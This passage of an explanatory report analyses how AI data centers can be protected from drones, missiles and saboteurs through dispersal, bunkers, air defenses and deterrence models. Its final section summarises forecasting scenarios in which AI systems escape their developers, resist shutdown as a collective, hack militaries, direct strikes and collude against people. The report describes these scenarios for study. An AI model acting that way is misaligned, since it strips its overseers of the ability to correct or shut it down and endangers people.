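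Drones and most of the missiles that threaten buildings cannot reach satellites, but some weapons can. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile in 2007. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* says China has since developed this capability into an operational system for attacking satellites in low orbit, where Starmind would be. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that enemies may jam satellites, blind their sensors or try to hack them. Satellites are hard to hide because they follow predictable paths that every major power can track.

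A very large constellation would still be hard to destroy one satellite at a time. If SpaceX launched all one million satellites, an attacker would have to destroy 100,000 to remove a tenth of the capacity. But debris can threaten other satellites for years, so collisions could spread the damage. The debris would also endanger any satellites the attacker owns, which gives countries such as China more reason to hold back than countries with few satellites.

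The constellation would also depend on a few places on the ground. Damaged satellites are hard to repair, so the owner would have to launch replacements. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* describes SpaceX's Starship as the only rocket currently on track to launch enough satellites cheaply enough, with competitors years behind. An attacker could stop replacements by destroying Starship's launch sites. Satellites already in orbit would keep working, but users would need ground stations or terminals to reach them.

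Brookings, another American think tank, points out that ultraviolet light can wear out the radiators that cool the chips, that maintenance is difficult, and that large structures are expensive to launch. Data centers in orbit are therefore unlikely to protect much of a country's compute in the next few years. If they become practical, they will probably be better suited to running finished models than to training the largest ones, because training a model across thousands of satellites requires very fast links between them.

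### What the owner gives up

Dispersal looks like a poor investment if the only aim is to make an attack more expensive. If each hit costs $5 million, as in the earlier drone example, and disables one site, an attacker would spend $115 million to disable Epoch AI's 23 sites, compared with $5 million for a single campus. The owner would have spent $410 million on the network to raise the attacker's cost by $110 million, a ratio of about 0.27, which would still favor offense.

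The risk of retaliation, rather than the price of the weapons, is probably what would stop a government from attacking. Disabling 23 sites requires a much larger operation than disabling one, which makes retaliation more likely. Dispersal therefore works best for an owner that can retaliate.

More sites also mean more staff and more chances for an insider to cause harm. Suppose each site has a 1% chance per year that someone inside helps an enemy. With 23 sites, the chance that this happens at one or more of them is 21%. If that person commits sabotage, the owner loses only a small part of its capacity. Theft is a bigger problem, because a distributed run often puts a complete copy of the model at every site. Dispersing training to protect it from missiles can therefore make the model easier to steal. Splitting the model's layers between sites would reduce that risk, but usually requires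 the sites to communicate more often.

Training also slows down, by an amount that depends on the links between sites. With dedicated fiber, the loss in Epoch AI's design is at most 5%. With DiLoCo at eight sites, wasting a third of the chips would set a developer back by about five months if its compute doubles every nine months. A developer in a close race might accept the risk of an attack to avoid such a delay, especially if it thinks an attack is unlikely.

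Dispersal would also make it harder for rivals to check how much computing power a developer has. Epoch AI notes that many proposals for regulating AI assume that the largest models need large data centers, which governments can find. A few dozen sites of several hundred megawatts each would still be visible in satellite images. Thousands of small sites could be much harder to find, but the previous calculations suggest that an owner could survive an attack with far fewer. A government could therefore disperse its computing power and still declare every site to its rivals.

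Whether a country should declare its sites depends on what it fears most. Declaring them tells an enemy where to aim, but it also makes agreements to limit AI easier to verify. Dispersal reduces the first-strike incentive, which is the gain from attacking before the rival does. In the example with a 10% leak rate, ten weapons have a 65% chance of disabling a rival's only campus, but if the rival has ten sites, they disable just one on average. If both countries disperse, neither gains much by striking first, and each has more time to find out whether an alarming report about the other is true.

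## Whether bunkers and air defenses can keep up with attackers

An owner that keeps its computing at a few large sites can still try to protect each of them. Passive protection, such as concrete or burial, limits the damage from a weapon that reaches the site, while active defense, such as interceptors and jamming, is meant to stop the weapon before it gets there.

### Concrete, nets and scattered spares

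A drone carrying a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage to a data center, according to ABC News, because the building is packed with servers and with power and cooling equipment. Simple protection is therefore worthwhile, since a screen or a thicker roof can stop a small drone from reaching the servers even if it would not stop a heavy missile.

The Russian government drew up guidelines for protecting data centers soon after the strikes of October 2026. *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* (Heins, 2026) describes three tiers of protection. The top tier is for sites whose loss could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more, and the lowest is for corporate sites that matter mainly to their owners. For existing sites, the guidelines recommend reinforced structures, jamming, drone defenses and measures to make the sites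 harder to see from the air.

The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) adds that the protection should cover cooling and power as well as the server halls. Some operators have already put up anti-drone nets. The measures could raise providers' prices by up to 10%, so a customer that pays $1 million a year would pay up to $100,000 more, which is much less than the cost of renting a second site.

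Spare equipment is another inexpensive protection, as long as one explosion cannot destroy both the spare and the original. Iran seems to have applied this principle at Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso report in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* that satellite images later showed at least 19 chillers scattered around the site, probably to protect them from another attack. Iran could move its chillers freely because the plant was not running, whereas a working data center could scatter only its spares.

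### The price of going underground

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no current defense can protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver. A state seeking dominance in AI might therefore bury its main site. They expect this to take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and to raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and expanding the site tenfold later would be prohibitively hard. Rivals could also sabotage the project during construction.

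The delay from building underground may matter more than the money. The largest AI sites now take a little under two years to build, so even by the low estimate, an underground one would take almost six. If a country's compute doubles every nine months, it would grow about 40-fold during the extra four years. The owner could fill the finished halls with the newest chips, but engineers would have set the power and cooling capacity years earlier.

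The cost estimate is harder to interpret because it covers the whole project, not just the digging. Epoch AI puts the cost of one above-ground AI building in Norway at $1.6 billion for 42 MW of computing hardware. At the same price per megawatt, an above-ground site would cost about $38 billion at 1 GW and $380 billion at 10 GW. Several hundred billion dollars would therefore be close to the ordinary price of a 10 GW site, but many times the ordinary price of a 1 GW site, which is about the size of today's biggest.

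Existing underground data centers are much smaller than either. Lefdal Mine Datacenter, which has 75 halls in a former olivine mine in Norway, may be Europe's largest data center by floor space. Oladimeji (2026) reports that it has 37 MW in operation and another 43 MW under construction, and that most of the caverns are still unused. It could expand to up to 200 MW, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Lefdal Mine quadruples power capacity of underground data center*. That is about a fifth of what the computing hardware at New Carlisle can draw.

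However, Lefdal opened two years after its developers announced it, because miners had already dug the halls. The long construction times that Hendrycks and colleagues expect are more plausible for a new cavern for a gigawatt data center than for a small site in an old mine. If all of Lefdal's 37 MW supplied AI hardware like that in Epoch AI's Norwegian example, the mine would hold the equivalent of about 45,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is a small share of a leading developer's compute, but it could keep a trained model running for a government and its armed forces after the larger sites were destroyed.

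A buried data center still depends on outside electricity and data cables, and it needs a way to get heat out of the mountain. Lefdal draws power from the regional grid and uses cold fjord water for cooling, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026). When its owners expanded the power supply, they put the new transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain, mainly to keep people and drones away from them, according to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*. Burying transformers makes sense because they are much harder to replace than a damaged power line.

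An attacker that cannot reach buried chips may therefore still stop them from running for a while. The owner would lose computing time but keep its most valuable hardware, much as Yandex did when its supercomputers survived.

Not every country has suitable rock. The UAE is mostly flat desert, though The Straits Times reports that officials there are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The governor of Russia's Kemerovo region proposed putting data centers in exhausted open-pit mines. The pit walls would give some protection, but a data center there would still need a strong roof against attacks from above.

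Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, plans to build data centers underground and is discussing a joint site with the mining company Nornickel. Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026) cites sources who expect burial to protect against drones but only some missiles. One of them ranked burial as the last of three levels of protection, after backup copies and dispersal. That order makes sense for most owners because backups cost much less than a bunker.

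### What bunker-busting bombs did to Fordow

Fordow, another Iranian enrichment plant, lies deep inside a mountain near Qom. In June 2025, American bombers attacked it with GBU-57s, 30,000-pound bombs that penetrate rock and concrete before they explode. The attack is the best recent test of how well deep burial protects against the strongest conventional weapons.

Accounts of the damage conflicted from the start. The White House's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities Have Been Obliterated* (2025) quoted Israel's Atomic Energy Commission as saying the strike had made Fordow inoperable. A leaked American intelligence report suggested far less damage, according to Ynet's *IAEA chief*.

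Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), took a position between the two. He said the bombs' vibration had disabled Fordow's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but that "annihilated" was too strong a word, according to the Washington Examiner's *Centrifuges at Iran’s Fordow ‘no longer operational,’ Grossi says*. He also said nobody had yet been able to fully assess the underground damage, according to The Media Line's *IAEA Says Iran’s Fordo Site Likely Suffered Major Damage*.

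Later evidence suggests that Fordow did stop working. Particle.news' *US Assessment Finds Fordow Crippled by June Strikes*, a summary of news reports, describes an American intelligence review from July 2025 which concluded that Fordow was largely destroyed but that Natanz and a third site, Isfahan, could resume enrichment within months. By November, Albright and colleagues saw no sign that Iran could enrich a significant amount of uranium anywhere. Fordow was nearly dormant, soil still blocked its entrances, and Iran would have to repair or rebuild the ventilation before using the plant again.

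The program survived, though. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that after more strikes in 2026, Iran still had enough highly enriched uranium for up to ten nuclear weapons if it enriched the material further. As much as 80 kg of it may be at Fordow, but nobody has confirmed that figure. Iran still keeps inspectors out of its most sensitive sites, so outsiders can't be sure how much damage the strikes did underground.

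An attack might similarly stop a buried data center's operations but leave its most compact assets, such as model weights, intact. Weights are even easier to preserve than uranium, because the owner can keep copies in other mountains.

Chips would probably survive an attack better than centrifuges did. At Natanz, about 15,000 underground centrifuges probably failed because of a sudden loss of power, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Centrifuges spin so fast that an abrupt stop can wreck them, whereas computers that lose power can usually restart. Chips also have no moving parts that vibration could throw off balance, although a strong enough shock would break circuit boards and cooling pipes.

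But burial could make surviving chips harder to recover. Yandex moved its supercomputers out of the damaged sites in less than three weeks. If bombs or landslides blocked the tunnels of a buried site, intact chips could be out of reach for months and lose much of their value.

The attack on Iran's nuclear sites also took more than 125 American aircraft, according to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as quoted by the White House. No other country is known to have bombs like the GBU-57, so deep burial protects a site from nearly every attacker. Israel had already badly damaged Iran's air defenses, and even the United States would find the same operation far more dangerous against a nuclear power with working air defenses.

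Countries are still developing both deeper bunkers and bombs that can reach them. Iran has nearly finished new tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, and Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) reports that a Pentagon agency has hurried to test munitions that may penetrate deeper than the GBU-57. If an owner takes six years to build a bunker, its rivals could develop a better bomb in that time.

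### What a hit costs each side

The earlier drone example, in which each hit cost the attacker $5 million, is one case of a general formula:

cost per expected hit = weapon price / leak rate

If a drone costs $50,000 but 5% of drones get through instead of 1%, the attacker pays only $1 million per hit, because it sends 20 drones on average and the defender shoots down 19 of them.

The defender's bill depends on its interceptors. It has to fire at all 20 drones, since it can't tell in advance which one will get through. With some invented interceptor prices, the costs are:

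| Price of one interceptor | Shots at each drone | Defender's cost per hit | Attacker's cost per hit | Attacker's cost ÷ defender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 1 | $80 million | $1 million | 0.0125 |
| $100,000 | 1 | $2 million | $1 million | 0.5 |
| $5,000 | 2 | $200,000 | $1 million | 5 |

The ratio in the last column is the price of a drone divided by the price of the interceptors fired at it. The leak rate does not affect this ratio because it changes both sides' costs per hit by the same factor. Shooting down more drones reduces the damage, but the defender spends less than the attacker only if the interceptors fired at each drone cost less than the drone.

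Shooting down drones can still be worth the money when the cost ratio is poor. If each hit on a data center does $100 million of damage, 20 drones would do $2 billion of damage without air defenses. Spending $80 million on the most expensive interceptors in the table would prevent $1.9 billion of that. Rich countries can afford such exchanges for a long time if they can buy enough interceptors.

Passive protection also raises the attacker's costs. If nets and concrete keep three-quarters of the drones that get past the air defenses from doing serious damage, each damaging hit costs the attacker $4 million instead of $1 million. The defender pays for the concrete once, and it keeps working after the interceptors run out, though repeated attacks could wear it down.

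### When the interceptors run out

The formula uses the same leak rate however many weapons arrive, which is accurate only while the defender still has interceptors. Suppose a site has 40 interceptors ready, fires one at each drone, and misses 5% of the time. If 40 drones arrive, two hit on average. If 60 arrive, the site has no interceptors left for the last 20, so the expected number of hits rises to 22. The attacker's cost per hit falls from $1 million to about $136,000.

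In the autumn of 2026, Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukraine's power grid and other key sites, taking advantage of a shortage of American Patriot interceptors, ABC News reports. Ukraine depends on Patriots mainly to stop ballistic missiles. The American war with Iran had drained the stocks, which left Ukraine's power stations more exposed. Data centers would have to compete with cities and armies for the same interceptors, and most governments would probably put their cities first.

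Russia's air defenses near the Yandex sites failed in October, for reasons that were not immediately clear. Nick Reiners of Eurasia Group said Russia has too few air defenses for so large a country. If he is right, better equipment at three data centers would have protected those buildings but left something else exposed.

The clustering of Russian data centers may make them somewhat easier to defend. Heins reports an estimate by a former head of Yandex Ukraine that around 80% of them are in Moscow and the surrounding region. Ukrainian drones can reach that region, but one set of air defenses can cover many sites there. Dispersing the data centers would give up that advantage.

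Defenders can respond to cheap drones with cheaper defenses. Small interceptor drones can cost less than the drones they destroy, and jammers use no ammunition. If the site with 40 interceptors also has jammers that turn away 60% of incoming drones, 24 out of 60 get past the jamming. The site has enough interceptors for all 24, and only about one drone hits on average, compared with 22 without the jammers.

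The real improvement is likely to be smaller because jamming works only on drones that depend on radio or satellite signals, and a slow interceptor cannot catch a fast drone. Jammers and interceptor drones also do little against ballistic missiles, but they help indirectly because a defender that stops drones cheaply can save its expensive interceptors for the missiles.

### Protecting a site from saboteurs

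Fences, guards and locked equipment rooms keep most outsiders away, and burying the transformers makes them harder to reach. Employees and contractors with access are harder to guard against, and concrete and air defenses were not designed to stop them. Hendrycks and colleagues list insiders among the dangers that would remain even if a state buried its data center, and a long construction project would give more people access to the site. Owners can vet staff and require two people to be present for critical work. They can also keep spare parts off site, so that an insider who destroys equipment causes a shorter outage.

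Military bases already have guarded perimeters. In November 2026 the US Army offered developers long leases on land at nine bases for commercial data centers, according to *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026). Every project must include its own power generation. The offer is reportedly part of a program to bring private investment into defense infrastructure, and Wilkins does not give protection from attack as a reason for it.

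Putting a data center on a military base could still make it safer in peacetime, and on-site power would protect it from sabotage of the public grid. The benefit is less certain in wartime, because an enemy may attack the base for other reasons. Stargate UAE is near an air base that hosts American troops and has been targeted by Iran during the war. A commercial data center on an American base might also look more like a military target, whoever its customers are.

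### Protecting a site from cheap drones

Protection against cheap drones is probably the most realistic goal for a company that works with its government. A company can provide its own nets, stronger roofs and spare equipment, but usually not air defenses. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* points out that technology companies have no armies or air defenses of their own and need the government's help. The Russian guidelines also call for a coordination center through which data center operators can reach the military, the police and the emergency services.

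Hardening helps most against drones that carry small warheads. The strikes in the Gulf and Russia reached data centers despite substantial air defenses, so an owner near a front line should plan for some drones to get through. Most drones can't reach data centers in the American interior or central China from abroad. If someone launched drones from nearby, finding the launch team would be a job for the police as much as for air defense crews.

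### Protecting a site from a major power's missiles

No affordable defense can make a large above-ground site safe from a determined major power. Interceptors can stop some ballistic missiles, but a major power can fire more missiles than one site has interceptors, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that current defenses can stop hypersonic missiles at all. Building deep underground would help considerably, but it would take years for a training site of a gigawatt or more, and a developer in a close race may not be willing to wait.

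Geography and fear of retaliation protect data centers better than bunkers and air defenses do. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* says the United States and China keep most of their data centers on their own territory, which protects them from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. It still urges defense planners to prepare for sabotage and conventional strikes, because a few dozen very large campuses could come to support much of the economy. CSIS wants the US government to declare, without naming specific companies, that it would treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States.

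Burying a whole AI project could also alarm the rivals it is meant to protect against. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend formal understandings not to fortify the largest data centers, modeled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed exposed to retaliation. A rival that saw a gigawatt bunker under construction would have several years to decide whether to attack before it was finished. A small underground reserve, with the weights and enough chips to run a finished model, would be much less threatening because it could keep a government's AI working after an attack but would not be enough on its own to win a race to superintelligence.

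## What changes when the rivals are AI systems and not states

Nearly all the evidence so far and most of the theory concern states. Lohn notes that research on the offense-defense balance has concentrated on conflict between nations. Newer work on AI has the same focus. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) map how two countries could build up their own AI and damage each other's, for example by sending drones against data centers as Iran did. In their model, countries own AI and compete over it, but AI is not itself a party to the conflict.

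Direct discussion of conflict between AI systems is mostly fiction and arguments about it. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes an American AI and a Chinese AI that both come to pursue goals their developers never intended. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) changes some of that scenario's assumptions and adds competitors. The scenarios show what some well-informed forecasters find plausible, but they are not evidence that events would go that way. Anything they don't cover can only be inferred from how states behave and what data centers need.

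### What an AI system can act through

Software cannot damage a distant building by itself. An AI system would need weapons or robots under its control, people it had hired or persuaded, or a state acting on its behalf.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* gives the most detailed account of the role of states. An American AI called Agent-4 plans to escape from its developer, but it treats escaping alone as a last resort because it would then have little compute and no powerful allies. It later offers itself to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen start to use it. Many put it in charge of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles. It hacks the military software of countries that refuse. Iranian drones then strike an American company's data center in the United Arab Emirates. Iran did hit data centers there in March 2026, but in a war between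 states.

If software could not be hacked, an AI system could control only the weapons that somebody knowingly gave it. A possible exception is a weapon whose software the AI wrote, if the AI also wrote the specification used to prove that software correct.

| What the system acts through | What it could do | What limits it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A host state's armed forces | Anything that state can do, including missile strikes | Leaders who can refuse, or shut the system down | Both scenarios |
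| Its own robots and drones | Attack without a human decision | The factories and time needed to build them | *AI 2027* |
| Hired or persuaded people | Sabotage single sites | Police, and people who change their minds | Partly the 2026 scenario, partly inference |
| Nothing | No physical attack | | Inference |

Only a host state's armed forces could destroy many large sites today. As long as the state's leaders make the final decision, the evidence about how states behave, including their fear of retaliation, still applies. If they let the AI decide, that evidence is much less useful.

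An AI system's host is also a danger to it, and may be a greater one than its rival, because the host can stop the system without firing a missile. In *AI 2027*, American officials arrange an emergency shutdown for any data center where they detect something suspicious. Agent-5, a far more capable successor to Agent-4, puts off an open coup because people could probably still "pull the plug".

### Drones that nobody can hack

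Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that cybersecurity will eventually favor the defender. He expects developers to use AI to find bugs in programs before releasing them. But secure software is only one of his three conditions for resisting a hostile superintelligence. Local authorities outside the AI's control must also run physical security, including protection against drones, and people must still want to defend themselves.

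Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that a country such as France would not be safe just because its power grid resisted hacking. The country would also have to defeat the hostile AI's robots and drones, which factories in both the United States and China would be producing by then. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* similarly argues that an attacker that wins in any one domain may break the whole defense if that domain is enough for a takeover.

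Unhackable software would also protect the attacker's weapons. Suppose 100 drones approach a data center. If the defender can hack half of them and shoots down 90% of the rest, five get through. If it cannot hack any and still shoots down 90%, ten get through, and each hit costs the attacker half as much. Jamming could still stop some drones, because it blocks radio signals without breaking into their software.

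Secure software also helps the defender, because the attacker cannot hack its radar or interceptors. If hacking could have disabled those defenses completely, all 100 drones would have arrived. When both sides have secure software, the result depends more on how many weapons and interceptors each has.

Physical forces take time to build, which could make a lead in AI less decisive. Kokotajlo fears that a defender whose AI was six months behind would lose. The researcher Tom Davidson replied in a comment on his post that six months should not matter much when physical infrastructure takes years to roll out.

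What changes depends on how fast robot factories can multiply. *AI 2027* estimates that an economy of robots and factories could double in about a year. A side with a six-month lead would then have about 1.4 times as many robots as its rival, which is useful but not overwhelming. The scenario also suggests that the doubling time might eventually fall to a few weeks. If it fell to one month, the same lead would mean 64 times as many robots.

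### Copies and the threat of punishment

In *AI 2027*, individual copies of Agent-4 do not resist being shut down, since developers stop and start copies all the time. But the collective of copies tries to preserve itself and gain influence, because surviving helps it achieve its other goals. If enough copies were running elsewhere, a strike on one data center would reduce such a system's capacity but not destroy it.

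Deterrence by punishment could be weaker against an AI system if its other copies would keep running after retaliation. In the earlier example of a missile strike, the risk of losing 200 units to retaliation left the attacking state 25 units worse off. If an AI system would lose only 40 units to the same retaliation, it would end up 55 units better off.

But copies also protect the target. If the rival also survived with reduced capacity, success might be worth only 30 units to the attacker instead of 100, which would leave the attacker 1 unit worse off. Copies make an AI system harder to punish, but they also reduce what it can gain by attacking a rival that has copies.

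The 2026 scenario gives two other reasons why its rogue AIs fear retaliation less than people do. They expect the United States to outcompete them eventually, even if they are cautious. They also value control of the world, and later of whole galaxies, so highly that they accept a large risk of destruction. A real AI system might have more reason to be careful, either because its goals required a great deal of computing, which a strike could destroy, or because it was already ahead. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. He was writing mainly about biological attacks, but the argument applies to drones too.

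A threat might work better against the host state, whose leaders could lose soldiers, cities and power stations, and who could stop running the AI. A system with many hosts would be harder to deter this way, since one government's decision would not stop the copies elsewhere. However, a stored copy cannot run without chips, so threatening everyone who might supply them could still have some effect.

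In both scenarios, the AIs bargain instead of going to war. The rogue AIs in the 2026 scenario estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over. They settle for three-quarters of the universe beyond Earth and leave the rest to an American AI and the people it serves.

In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs design a joint successor and gradually replace themselves with it. The gradual replacement makes cheating dangerous, because a side that broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight the new AI on 30% of its own infrastructure as well as everything its rival had.

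Commenters on Kokotajlo's post disagreed about whether rival AIs would cooperate against people. Lukas Finnveden thought they probably would, because they could find ways to communicate and people were unlikely to offer them a large share of future resources. Davidson thought people might offer AIs a better deal, since people have legal institutions to back their promises, and a single AI that sided with people could expose the others. If AI systems can make reliable bargains, their vulnerable data centers are less likely to lead to a war between them, though people may not like the terms of those bargains.

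### When rivals depend on the same equipment

Two AI companies may rent space in the same building, draw power from the same grid, use the same cables and buy chips from the same factory. An attack on any of these could also harm the attacker, which would probably deter some attacks, though neither scenario covers this.

Suppose two rival AI systems have 100 units of compute each, and one regional grid powers 50 of the target's units and 30 of the attacker's. If the attacker shuts down that grid, the target is left with 50 units and the attacker with 70. The attacker has given up 30 units to gain a lead of 20. If each system had 50 units on that grid, the attacker would gain no lead.

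An AI system that attacked a power grid or network cable it shared with a rival would also harm itself. A missile that hit only the rival's building would avoid most of that harm, so sharing a grid or cable discourages precise strikes less than it discourages attacks on the shared infrastructure. Sharing a building gives more protection, because a strike could destroy both systems' chips.

A shared chip supplier restrains an attacker only if the attacker would suffer about as much as its rival. In *AI 2027*, Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC supplies more than 80% of American AI chips. A system that is already ahead might also gain if a factory that both sides use were destroyed. If it had 100 units of computing power and its rival had 50, destroying the factory would help keep the rival from catching up.

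Shared infrastructure probably offers the least protection where a physical attack is most likely. Rival systems that use the same building or grid are usually under one government, which would treat an attack as a crime. Systems hosted by states hostile to each other share much less infrastructure, and they will share even less as more data centers have their own power plants and more countries build their own chip factories.

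### The fear of being struck first

Even rivals that both prefer peace may attack out of fear. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) studied whether two rational players could end up at war for this reason. He later included the analysis in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), illustrating it with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each might shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

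Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, showed how to calculate the "critical risk", the perceived chance of being attacked above which striking looks better than waiting.

A simple version of the calculation needs four quantities. Being struck would cost D, and the rival will strike with probability q. A first strike would remove a share s of the rival's ability to retaliate, and it has other costs C. Waiting costs qD on average. Striking costs (1 − s)D + C, because the rival hits back with whatever it has left. Striking therefore pays when qD is greater than (1 − s)D + C, or, after dividing by D, when

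q > (1 − s) + C/D

If C is one-fifth of D, the thresholds are:

| Share of retaliation a first strike removes (s) | Chance of being attacked above which striking pays |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | Never, even if an attack is certain |

Suppose a satellite image makes a rival's attack seem 40% likely. A side that could prevent 90% of the rival's retaliation would do better to strike first, but one that could prevent only 30% would do better to wait.

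Shared infrastructure makes striking less attractive because it raises C. If an attack also destroyed some of the attacker's own computing, worth 30% of D, the threshold with s at 0.9 would rise from 0.3 to 0.6. A system with many copies also has less reason to strike out of fear, because copies lower D. If D fell from 100 to 40 while C stayed at 20, C/D would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and the threshold would again be 0.6.

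The model simplifies a great deal. It covers a single decision, assumes that the rival will certainly retaliate, and assumes that full retaliation would do as much harm as a first strike by the rival. It also assumes that the attacker knows s, although nobody could be sure how much would survive.

Most importantly, the model leaves out anything the attacker might win. A prize worth G would lower the threshold by G/D. If G were 30% of D and s were 0.9, the threshold would fall from 0.3 to zero, so even the slightest fear would justify an attack. A race to superintelligence could offer a prize at least that large.

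### How false alarms can feed each other

Schelling found that when players are calm and know the risks, each side's fear does not keep increasing the other's until somebody attacks. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack is worth h, being surprised is worth −h, and an attack by both is worth 0. Each player also has some chance of attacking irrationally or by accident. Peace is stable if that chance is below 1 − h for both players. If it is higher for either, both attack.

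With h at 0.5, both players are willing to wait if each side has a 20% chance of an accidental attack, but both attack if the chance is 80%. Between those two values, the players' fear of each other does not gradually increase the danger.

The danger can build up, however, if the players depend on imperfect warning systems. Schelling's example is a system that may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or a plane for a seagull. A player that becomes more worried will react to weaker signals, which makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to attack by mistake. That gives its rival more reason to worry.

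In a simplified version of this process, each side starts with a 2% chance of attacking by mistake. If each percentage point of risk from the rival adds half a point to a side's own risk, both end up at 4%, and if it adds 0.9 of a point, both end up at 20%. If it adds a full point or more, the risk keeps growing until one side attacks.

AI systems might interpret warnings more accurately than people do, but they might also act on them within seconds, before anyone could check them. Because unhackable software would keep out spies, each side would have to rely more on outside signs, such as satellite images and troop movements.

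### Computing that survives a first strike

Ellsberg recommended protecting retaliatory weapons in ways that did not make a first strike much more effective. One of his examples was missile submarines, which an enemy could not easily destroy. He contrasted them with exposed missiles in Europe, which would be useful in an American first strike but easy for the Soviet Union to destroy. Such missiles could make Soviet leaders more afraid of an attack and readier to strike first.

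Survivable computing can calm a rivalry in the same way, but only if it supports retaliation. If a country could retaliate with submarines that needed no data center, destroying its AI sites would barely change s. If its drones and command systems depended on models running at one campus, destroying that campus could remove most of its ability to respond. In that case, a small protected reserve that could run those models would lower s much more than protecting a huge training site. The reserve would change the rival's calculation only if the rival knew it existed.

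It can make sense to help a rival protect itself. Schelling gives the example of two business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy one for them, because otherwise they can't do business. Similarly, a government could agree to leave its rival's backup sites alone, since a rival that expected to survive an attack would be less likely to panic.

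A treaty that left each country with only two or three large AI sites might make a first strike more tempting, if retaliation depended on those sites. Schelling pointed out that when a surprise attack is the main danger, the usual answers about disarmament can be wrong, because what matters is how many missiles survive a first strike.

The period before the protection is ready may be the most dangerous. Suppose an attack today would remove 90% of a country's ability to retaliate, but only 30% once it finishes dispersing its computing in three years. With C/D at 0.2, its rival's threshold for striking first is 0.3 now and will be 0.9 later. A rival that thinks it has a 40% chance of eventually being attacked has a reason to strike now but will have none in three years. The construction might also raise that 40%, because once protected, the country could attack a still-exposed rival with less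 fear of retaliation.

The 2026 scenario has a similar dangerous period. Its rogue AIs force a confrontation in December 2027 because they expect the United States to use its larger supply of compute to pull ahead. After the deal, manufacturers still need nearly a year to produce enough chips to enforce it. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute, and the deal could collapse at any moment.

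Rivals could reduce this danger by protecting their computing at roughly the same pace and starting with the quickest measures, such as storing copies of the weights and a small reserve of chips. If those early measures cut s from 0.9 to 0.6, the threshold would double from 0.3 to 0.6.
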